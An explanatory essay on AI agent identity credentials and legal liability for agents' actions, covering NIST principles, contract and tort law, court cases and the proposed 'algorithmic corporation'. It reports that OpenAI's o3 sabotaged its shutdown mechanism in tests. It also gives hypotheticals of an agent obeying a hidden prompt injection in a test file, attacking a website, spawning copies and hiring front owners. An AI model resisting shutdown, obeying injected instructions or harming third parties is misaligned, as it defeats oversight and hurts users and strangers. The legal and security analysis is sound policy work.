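In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used the comments to criticise some common habits. People share their passwords with agents, so a service can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. They also leave long-lived keys in files and logs where others can find them. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly limited tokens and separate credentials for agents. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the limits along a chain and help narrow authority at each handover, which is roughly what the firm's helper agent needs.

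NIST expects consumer cases to be harder than company ones. A business has little control over a stranger's agent, and if the user has shared a password, the business may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. NIST concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will go on sharing their passwords.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented principles for these systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, there are ten principles, and they apply to consumers' agents as well as companies' own. Under them, an agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't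 be able to alter the record of its actions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practical guide. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI). The principles are a starting point for designing such systems but don't oblige a cloud provider to ask for a credential.

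An international group of researchers, companies and government institutes reached similar conclusions after a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. The group listed "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't transfer. Anyone dealing with the agent could then verify its identity, investigators could attribute its actions, and somebody could intervene if it malfunctioned.

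The ban on transfers still allows a helper agent, because the main agent keeps its own credential and issues a new, narrower one in the helper's name. If it gave the helper a copy of its own credential, the provider couldn't tell the two agents apart and the helper could spend the full $100.

Under the Singapore principle, cloud platforms should also tie an agent's credentials to a trusted environment, so that a thief can't use them anywhere else. Google Cloud already offers this for agents that run on its systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that they come from that product. The signature identifies only the product, so the provider would still need to know which user the agent was working for.

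### What a valid credential proves

If the helper's request passes all six checks, the provider knows that the $100 authorisation was signed with the firm's key, that the $20 one was signed with the main agent's key, and that neither has been altered. It also knows that the sender holds the helper's key and that both credentials were valid when it last checked. If the firm later complained about a $10 rental, the provider could show that the rental was within the limits.

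The chain only partly meets the five "Know Your Agent" checks in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. It best covers what the agent is permitted to do. It also names the firm as the legal person behind the agent, but doesn't show that the firm exists. An agent ID could name the subscription seller as the operator and describe the agent's abilities, though the provider would have to trust whoever wrote the description. The firm can revoke the agent's authority, but perhaps only the seller can pause the agent itself.

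Companies have begun to sell such checks. Otsuka and colleagues mention a "Know Your Agent" platform from the identity company Vouched, and find that the available products use incompatible formats and rules. A provider might have to support several of them or turn away agents with valid credentials.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the principal is real. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account as one way to identify the user, but an agent could open an email account in an invented name, create a key and sign its own authorisation. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that attackers can register valid digital identifiers at almost no cost. Their framework therefore ties each agent to a responsible human, but somebody still has to check that the human exists. The provider could do this once, when the firm opens its account, and rely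 on the result for later credentials. It would also need to know who may sign for the firm, because the freelancer might not be authorised to spend the firm's money.

A valid signature also does not prove that the right person used the key. A thief with the helper's key could spend at most $20, and only until Wednesday. A thief with the firm's key could write new credentials with any budget, so the firm should keep that key well away from its agents. NIST recommends tokens that work only if the sender also proves possession of a key. Such tokens stop a thief who copies a token from a log, but not one who also takes the key or who controls the machine where the agent runs.

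The agent may have been fooled. Suppose one of the test files contains a hidden instruction to rent a server and give a stranger access to it. The helper follows the instruction, and its request passes every check because it comes from the right agent and is within the budget. The credential limits the firm's loss to $20, but the stranger has a server in the firm's name for ten hours. SpruceID compares such prompt injection to a presentation attack, in which somebody holds up a photograph to a face scanner.

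An agent's software can also change while its credential stays valid. Ramil and colleagues worry that an operator could register one model and then secretly replace it with a malicious one. They propose recording a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with what the registered model should do. This might reveal a crude substitution, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same input.

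Finally, the credential doesn't control what the server does. The helper's scope mentions tests, but the server will run whatever the agent loads onto it. Ten hours of guessing passwords could look much the same on the provider's meters as running software tests for that long, and with confidential computing the provider couldn't look inside the server to tell which it was.

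## When the person behind the agent must pay or answer for harm

A valid credential can show that the testing firm authorised its agent to rent a server, but not who pays when the agent rents far too many servers, or who compensates a stranger whose website the server attacks. Courts answer these questions with contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Most of the rules are older than AI agents. They work fairly well for contracts, less well for harm to strangers, and hardly at all when the principal can't be found or can't pay.

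### Forty servers over a weekend

Suppose the agent needs one server but rents forty at 9 p.m. on Friday, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday. At $2 an hour each, the forty servers cost $4,800 over those sixty hours, compared with $120 for one. The firm tells the provider that no human agreed to the rental.

That argument would probably fail in most of the United States because of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* puts it. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person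 reviewing what it does, so the term covers both the firm's AI agent and the provider's ordering system. The drafters wrote that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters counted the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own because they regarded the agent as a tool. One of their examples is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a certain level. They wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine instead.

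The provider can use any evidence, including the access token, to prove that the order came from the firm. If a thief used the token, the order wasn't the firm's act, though the firm might have trouble proving it. The firm might still owe the money if it agreed to terms that make customers responsible for everything done with their tokens.

Section 10's main protection against errors wouldn't help the firm, because the buyer's own program made the mistake. That protection lets an individual undo an order after making a mistake in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. Another rule applies when the two sides have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them follows it. If the provider had promised to ask the firm for a confirmation code before starting more than ten servers, and didn't, the firm might be able to cancel the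 order.

Even that is doubtful, because section 10 covers errors in transmission between the parties. If the freelancer had asked for four servers and the agent had ordered forty, the case would resemble the drafters' example, in which a buyer's system turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. But if he had only told the agent to get the tests finished, there would be no correct number to compare with the order.

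The firm would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. An American court may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. An order for forty servers from an account that had never used more than one might give the provider such a reason. But cloud providers sell the ability to expand suddenly, so a large order isn't suspicious in itself.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached similar results in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 and published with a guide for countries that want to enact it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. The 1999 drafters assumed that a program stays within its preset instructions, but the Model Law expressly covers systems that don't always behave the same way.

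Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests that a court consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The firm fits these criteria better than the subscription seller, which only runs the system as a service. The freelancer might count as the user because he gave the instruction, but the guide leaves agency law in place, so he could still have been acting for the firm.

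The firm can't escape article 7 by showing that it never expected forty servers. Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives it a narrow defence. The provider can't rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the provider knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known. The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, and a provider could do so with a clause like Stripe's, which makes the user responsible even for purchases that result from a hallucination. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains ready-made clauses for businesses based on the Model Law, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

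### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

If the firm claims that the provider should have noticed the mistake, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine, because nobody at the provider saw the order either. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on this.

Quoine, which ran a crypto exchange, changed some passwords in April 2017 but forgot to update the program that made most of the exchange's offers to buy and sell. With fewer offers available, the exchange's software classified two customers as unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software was set to charge 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth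 about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known or should have known that only someone making a mistake would pay it.

The majority sided with B2C2 on the contract. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but they were not mistaken about the terms of the trades. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority examined the programmers' state of mind from when they wrote the program until the contract was formed. It also counted the knowledge of anyone running the program who learned of a mistake during that time and let the program continue in order to profit from it. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and the trial judge had found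 no plan to exploit other people's errors. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach would require the testing firm to show what the provider's programmers knew. A system that accepts an order for forty servers from anyone with a valid token isn't designed to exploit mistakes. The firm would have a better case if the provider's engineers had learned that agents were sending duplicate orders and kept filling them for the money.

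The decision is less helpful when the AI agent itself notices an error. Suppose the provider accidentally lists servers at 2 cents an hour instead of $2. The firm's agent recognises the mistake and rents forty for the weekend, paying $48 instead of $4,800. The freelancer is asleep, and the model's developer has never heard of this provider. If only human knowledge counts, the firm can keep the bargain because no person knew about the error, even though the agent's logs might show that it did.

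The court tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it could work backwards from the trades to what Boonen had decided. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request, and the freelancer who instructs it hasn't programmed it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* questions whether a court can still find that the user intended terms that an AI chose autonomously. The article quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

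On that view, the instruction "keep the tests running" might not bind the firm to pay for forty servers. It would be strange if a firm could avoid its bills by giving vaguer instructions. The American drafters' position, that intention comes from using the machine, seems better suited to ordinary purchases. The provider could also ask for the value of whatever the firm received, though forty idle servers may have been worth little to the firm.

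### An account opened with false details

In the second dispute, the agent applies to a new provider and has to state on the form whether the company has any foreign owners. It overlooks the investor in Lisbon and answers no. The provider later discovers the error, closes the account and claims the cost of investigating it.

The best-known case about false statements by a company's AI system is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and, as the tribunal understood its argument, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal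 entity responsible for its own actions.

The tribunal rejected this. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

The same reasoning would make the firm responsible for what its agent tells a provider if the firm didn't take reasonable care. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada's chatbot was answering a grieving consumer on behalf of a seller. A cloud provider is a business that could have checked the agent's answer, so the firm might argue that the provider shouldn't have relied on an unverified form.

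Fraud is harder to prove than negligence, because the provider must normally show that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If the freelancer had told the agent to write whatever would get the account open, that might be enough. If he had given no such instruction, the court would again have to look for a human state of mind. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would let a court infer what a person intended from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

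The agent might also invent a company. The provider could still try to prove under section 9 that the real firm was behind the order, for example from the payment or the internet address. A completely anonymous application is more difficult. The American drafters thought that a visitor who accesses a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything may have no legal relationship with its owner. Cloudflare shows an agent a notice about terms when the agent opens a temporary account. That notice may well create a contract with whoever is using the agent, but Cloudflare would have no named person to enforce it against.

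### Permission from the user and permission from the service

The provider might object to software filling in the form even if every detail is true. The firm can authorise its agent to act for it, but it can't give permission on the provider's behalf.

The main American case on this difference, *Amazon v Perplexity*, concerns shopping. The AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could browse and buy through users' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says Amazon also alleged that the access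 continued after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission.

On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that the company probably lacked authorisation whether or not users had let its assistant into their accounts. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts for its agents. The injunction was on hold during the appeal.

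On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, probably "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court described how the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It concluded that the assistant can't operate wholly independently. McCarthy had called the first ruling "a shockingly poor effort", and he thought the appeal judges seemed to agree with him (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

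The appeal court asked who accesses the site, not whether Perplexity was authorised, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), so it did not hold that a user's permission is as good as Amazon's. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, which kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The August ruling concerns only "access" under the hacking laws and leaves tort claims open, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case went back to the district court, but FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal.

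A cloud provider that bans agents must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the customer. It can close the account if the customer breaks the terms, and perhaps claim damages, but it can't count on hacking laws to stop the company that supplies the agent.

Where the agent runs may matter a great deal. The testing firm's agent runs on the subscription seller's systems and connects to providers from there, so a court might find that the seller itself accesses the provider's computers. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Such agents would also make the customer's file less informative, because the logged internet addresses would be the freelancer's and would no longer identify the seller.

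### An attack on a stranger's website

In the third dispute, the agent uses its rented server to flood an online shop with requests. The shop is offline for a day and loses $30,000. The shop has no contract with the firm, so the rules about electronic orders don't help it.

The shop's most obvious claim is negligence. It would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty to take care, that the firm was careless, that the carelessness caused the attack, and that the shop suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates. The last requirement could defeat the claim immediately, because courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. A day's lost sales may fall into that category, while the shop could more easily recover compensation for physical damage to its machines.

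Carelessness depends on what precautions were reasonable. In the 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a $100 filter that limits which websites the server can contact would have prevented the attack, which caused $30,000 in harm. If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 200, the expected loss was $150, and the firm should have bought the filter. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was $30, and leaving out the filter wasn't negligent.

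Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI agents. In practice, the shop would look for warnings the firm ignored, controls it switched off, or permissions the agent didn't need. Each new report of an agent attacking outsiders, as in the 2026 incidents, makes it harder for a firm to claim it couldn't have foreseen an attack.

The shop could also claim that the subscription seller or the model's developer was careless. Either may have known more about the agent's tendencies than the firm did. They also hold much of the evidence, so the shop might have to sue before it can find out what went wrong.

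### Why software isn't an employee

If a human employee had launched the attack in the course of his work, the shop would have a simpler claim. Under vicarious liability, an employer must normally pay for such wrongs, so the shop would have to show that the employee was at fault, but not that the firm chose or supervised him badly. The rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors, so the firm might not be liable in this way for the freelancer's own negligence.

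Software doesn't fit the rule because it isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can't agree to act for a principal, owe that principal loyalty or appear as a defendant. Courts might still apply the rules on a human agent's authority by analogy when they decide whether an AI agent's purchase binds the firm.

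The difference also matters to a provider, because a person who falsely claims authority is usually liable to whoever relied on the claim. If the freelancer lied about his authority, the provider could sue him, but if the software made the same claim on its own, the provider could only look for a person behind it to sue.

Treating software as a tool binds the firm to orders it never saw, which helps the provider's contract claim. The shop's tort claim is harder to win, because people generally pay for harm done with a tool only if they used it carelessly or meant to cause the harm. The firm might therefore owe the provider $4,800 for servers nobody wanted and owe the shop nothing for the $30,000 of damage that one of those servers caused.

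The shop might also try the CFAA, which lets victims of hacking sue for certain losses. This requires a mental state that the firm may not have had. Alston & Bird distinguish three situations:

- If the user tells the agent to break in, the agent is just the instrument of the user's crime.
- If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with strong hacking abilities, much depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable. Deliberately avoiding finding out how the agent gets its results could count as knowledge.
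- If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, criminal intent will be very hard to prove.

They knew of no case on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an AI agent. The ruling for Perplexity might leave users worse off in civil cases. If the user is the one who accesses a site through an agent, the user also looks like the natural defendant when the access is unlawful.

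### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to a firm in this position, the subscription seller and the model's developer.

The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The shop must still prove its claim, and defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame somebody else. The firm can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent decided to attack the shop, but it can argue that it took every reasonable precaution and had no reason to expect an attack. Those two arguments will often rest on the same facts, so the law's effect may be smaller than it first appears. Alston & Bird sees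 the law as part of a broader reluctance among legislators to let people use a technology's autonomy to avoid responsibility.

### Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent

Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the harm the attack caused, no matter how careful it had been. In the Carroll Towing example, it would owe the shop $30,000 whether the chance of an attack was 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000.

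Supporters point out that the shop wouldn't have to reconstruct what happened inside a system that even its developer may not fully understand. Strict liability also affects whether people use agents at all, as well as how carefully they use them. Suppose an agent saves a firm $20 a month but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an average of $30 a month in harm to strangers. Under negligence law, the careful firm pays for none of that harm, so it keeps the agent running. Strict liability would make the firm pay for the harm, so it would save an average of $10 a month by switching the agent off.

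Opponents reply that the firm may have little control over the danger. It can limit the agent's budget and permissions, but it can't retrain the model or test it the way the developer can. American courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and an agent that runs software tests doesn't seem comparable. The cost of insurance might also keep small firms from using agents that would do more good than harm.

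The greater the liability, the more a compute buyer gains by hiding behind an anonymous wallet or a hired front. Strict liability would fall most heavily on the firms that identify themselves, unless providers also checked who their customers were.

European institutions have disagreed about this. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for the rest. In 2022 the European Commission instead proposed a directive that would have kept the fault requirement but made fault easier to prove, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers, rather than operators, strictly liable for defective software. It compensates only individuals, so the shop couldn't claim under it if it were a company.

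A compromise would be to treat the agent like an employee. The firm would pay even if it wasn't at fault, but only if the agent's conduct would have been negligent in a person. The shop would no longer need to prove that the firm had supervised the agent badly. Courts would still have to decide how careful an AI agent should be, which may be difficult because agents can do some things far better than people and others much worse.

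### Principals whom a judgment can't reach

All these claims need a defendant. If the shop doesn't know who rented the server, an American court may let it sue an unnamed person and may order the provider to hand over its records. If those records show only a crypto wallet's address, the shop would have to pay lawyers to continue the search at an exchange.

Pursuing a principal abroad may be expensive, even if the principal is easy to name. The shop must find a court with power over the defendant, and then usually ask a court in the defendant's country to enforce the judgment. This could be worthwhile for $30,000, but the provider with an unpaid bill of $4,800 would probably give up.

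The principal may also be insolvent. Suppose the firm has $5,000 left and owes $50,000, including the $30,000 judgment. If all its creditors rank equally, each receives ten cents on the dollar, and the shop gets $3,000. The provider's records may identify the firm's beneficial owners, including the investor in Lisbon, but the shop normally can't collect from them, because owning part of a company doesn't in itself make someone liable for its debts.

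Insolvency also weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm with $5,000 can't lose more than that, so it gains nothing financially by spending $6,000 to prevent a loss of $30,000. Strict liability wouldn't change this. Compulsory insurance might, since the insurer would have to pay and would presumably ask how the firm controlled its agents.

The hardest case is an agent whose principal is absent. If the testing firm has closed and the agent keeps renting servers with leftover money, the shop could argue that the people who wound up the firm were careless not to switch it off. That argument weakens if the agent has since earned its own money, moved to another provider and started copies of itself, because each step makes it harder to show that the original carelessness caused this attack. UNCITRAL's rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and by then there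 may be no such person. Existing law doesn't allow the shop to sue the software itself, though some scholars have proposed changing that. If the agent paid for its server in advance, the provider has lost nothing, and the shop bears the whole $30,000 loss.

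## Proposals to register agents or give them a company of their own

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that could hold money, make contracts and appear in court, so that a seller could sue it. Eventually, AI agents that deal with the public would have to act through one. A public register would list these companies, and a cloud provider could check it before renting out a server.

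### Which person and which AI

Customer checks and delegation credentials are mostly meant to establish thin identity, meaning which person is behind an AI's action. To establish thick identity, meaning which AI acted, somebody has to sort the copies, sessions and helpers running at any moment into lasting actors with reasonably consistent goals, then attribute each action to the right one.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but insufficient. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, broke or hard to find, and even a solvent principal nearby may have been unable to prevent the harm. They imagine a legal system in which a Walmart employee kills people and only Walmart can be held liable. Walmart should be liable if a manager ordered the killing or hired carelessly, but managers can't watch everyone all the time, while the employee can prevent the crime by not committing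 it.

The testing firm is in a similar position. An agent's goals depend on its training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters, and nobody knows exactly what the combination will produce. The firm could check every step, but then it would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

The alternative is to penalise the AI, which works only if the penalty falls on the right AI. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame, and the law has to punish both. The law therefore has to draw the boundaries between actors according to their goals.

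Nobody can reliably draw those boundaries for AIs. Suppose the testing agent starts twenty copies of itself and one of them attacks the shop. The copies may share a goal, or each may pursue only its own task. Agents built on different companies' models may work towards the same goal. A long-running agent may have its model, instructions and memory replaced one after another. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its internal workings, and two AIs can behave alike for different reasons.

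### A company owned by people and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this counting problem with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Suppose the testing firm's founder registers an A-corp, puts $500 into it and gives its secret key to the agent. The A-corp can now hold money, rent servers, sue and be sued. The founder must disclose that she owns it, and any sale of it takes effect only when it appears in the public record.

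An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate, a signature made with its key. Whoever holds the main key can spend the money, sign contracts, settle lawsuits and issue narrower permissions to other AIs, much as in a chain of delegation credentials. A properly certified order binds the A-corp regardless of which AI sent it. The A-corp can't plead that a helper exceeded its authority, because no AI inside it is legally a separate actor. Under the existing American rules, a firm could argue that an order placed with a stolen token wasn't its act, but an A-corp that had lost control of its key probably couldn't use that defence.

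This certainty benefits the provider, but Arbel and colleagues would also give owners limited liability. If the agent rented forty servers for the weekend, the bill would be $4,800, and the provider could collect only from the A-corp's $500. Under ordinary contract law, the firm would probably owe the whole bill. The online shop might win its case more easily, since the attack would be the A-corp's own act, but it too could collect only from the $500.

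Courts could still make the founder pay if she had deliberately underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with her own or used it for fraud. She would also be liable for her own negligence and for any harmful instructions she gave. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these exceptions readily, and they are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. They prefer limited liability partly because it would give people a reason to adopt A-corps before the law required them.

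### Whether an AI would protect the company's money

The argument that A-corps would solve the problem of thick identity has six steps:

1. An AI agent acts to bring about certain goals.
2. Almost any goal requires money, and the agent needs compute to run at all.
3. The A-corp holds the money and pays for the compute, and spending either requires the certificate.
4. If the A-corp breaks a contract or harms somebody, a court can take its money.
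5. The AIs in charge therefore guard the certificate. They give broad powers only to AIs that they expect to share their goals.
6. A-corps that choose badly lose their money and can't pay for compute. The survivors behave like single actors with consistent goals, and they take legal penalties into account.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI told to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another AI, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks to help. The first AI could let the second look up taxi prices but not spend money, then extend its powers later if it proved reliable. Nobody outside the A-corp would need to know how many AIs were involved or what each was trying to achieve.

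The first step requires only that an AI behave as though it were pursuing something, whether or not it feels fear or desire. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adjust their choices as legal penalties change. The simulation is some evidence that models respond to penalties they are told about, though a simulated penalty is more immediate than a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". If a change of wording can alter an AI's behaviour that much, its goals may not be stable enough for the later steps.

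An AI might also have no use for the money by the time a court takes it. If the agent's only goal is to finish tonight's tests, a judgment next year won't affect that goal. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) cites the example of an AI built to maximise widget production, whose best plan might be to commission a factory and then destroy itself. The threat of losing money should be a stronger incentive for an A-corp with years of work ahead of it.

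An A-corp also has more reason to obey the law when it has more to lose. Suppose an illegal shortcut would save $100 and carries a 10 percent chance of a judgment that takes everything the A-corp owns. An A-corp with $500 has an expected loss of $50, so it gains by taking the shortcut, while one with $5,000 has an expected loss of $500 and does not. A minimum capital requirement would therefore strengthen the fourth step, but it would also make A-corps less attractive to small firms.

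The founder can weaken the incentive as well, because she can pay out all the A-corp's money to herself and close it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI whose only goal is to do what the founder asked may not need a salary. But the proposal is meant for AIs whose goals differ from their owners', and such an AI would have less reason to protect money it might never get to use.

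The third step assumes that the agent can't easily get compute any other way. Arbel and colleagues compare a copied AI model without compute to DNA in a test tube. They expect compute sellers to prefer A-corps as customers because sellers can enforce contracts with them. But a seller paid in advance from a crypto wallet has little to enforce, and an agent with a stolen access token doesn't need a willing seller.

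The final step, selection, would remove A-corps that lose money, including some that have to pay for harm they cause. It wouldn't remove an A-corp that profits from undetected crimes, so selection also depends on good enforcement.

### Owners in name only

An agent could pay a stranger $200 to register an A-corp and hand over the key. The register would then list a real person with genuine papers who knew nothing about the agent's plans. Limited liability makes this less risky for the stranger than opening a cloud account in their own name, because they normally wouldn't owe the provider's bill.

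Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage AIs from creating large numbers of A-corps. But LoPucki found in 2018 that an ordinary company could cost as little as $70 to form in some places, so ten would cost $700 plus whatever the fronts charged. Registering an A-corp would need to cost considerably more, or involve a serious check on the owner, to prevent AIs from creating them in large numbers.

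Recording sales publicly would help against the common trick of selling a company without recording the buyer. LoPucki describes this happening with some "shelf companies", which a business forms in advance and sells later. Under the A-corp rules, the seller would remain the legal owner until the record changed. Recording sales would not expose a front who never transfers ownership, because the register correctly names him as the owner.

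LoPucki cites investigators who found that front men usually confess and cooperate when the police come. But if an agent hired a front man online and paid him in crypto, he might have nothing to reveal except a wallet address. Courts could hold front men liable for recklessly handing over a key, which would at least make them more expensive to hire.

### A register that a provider can check

The register would record each A-corp's existence, ownership and public keys. A provider could check a signature against it much as a browser checks a website's certificate, and Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The register could also specify what each key may do. For example, one key might be able to commit the A-corp to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date.

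If the founder's A-corp asked to rent a $2-an-hour server for ten hours, the provider could proceed as follows:

1. It looks up the A-corp's number and confirms that the registration is current.
2. It has the agent sign a fresh random number and checks the signature against the registered public key.
3. It confirms that this key may rent servers, spend $20 and act on this date.
4. It takes the $20 in advance or satisfies itself that the A-corp can pay.
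5. It opens the account in the A-corp's name and keeps the signed request.

The fourth check matters because the provider normally can't collect from the founder. The fifth lets an investigator trace the server to the A-corp and then to its owner, even if the agent no longer exists.

It is less clear whether the provider would learn the founder's name. Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans. But they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid and the bank withholds the customer's identity unless the law compels disclosure. If the register worked that way, the provider couldn't compile the file on foreign owners that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require. The register's operator would have to check the owners on the provider's behalf or release their names. The five checks would show that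 the A-corp was bound to pay for the server, but not that the founder had wanted it.

Some businesses would demand A-corp credentials without being told to, especially for deals on credit. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this wouldn't be enough:

- The victims of accidents never chose to deal with the agent. The online shop is an example.
- A dishonest agent can present false credentials, and some people will believe them.
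- The buyer and the seller may both prefer anonymity.
- A business may prefer not to ask, because checking costs money and drives away customers.

The last two reasons seem to apply to compute already, since Conway provides servers to anonymous wallets. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials for significant transactions and businesses to check them. A business that didn't check could share liability for harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented fraudulent credentials could face civil or criminal penalties.

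They also describe a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would not cover an agent renting ordinary servers unless regulators treated compute as one of those areas. Even under the full version, people buying for themselves would not need an A-corp, so an agent could pretend to be a person, and the provider would need a way to tell the difference.

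### Companies with no human in control

LoPucki considered companies run by algorithms a serious danger. He was responding to the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who had worked out how American law might already allow them. In one version, a person creates two limited liability companies whose founding agreements put software in charge, makes each company the only member of the other, and then withdraws. LoPucki thought this was probably possible in all or nearly all American states. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered critics who expected the courts to find a way to prevent it.

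LoPucki tested part of the idea. He formed a Delaware corporation with no board of directors and another company as its manager. Delaware accepted an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing.

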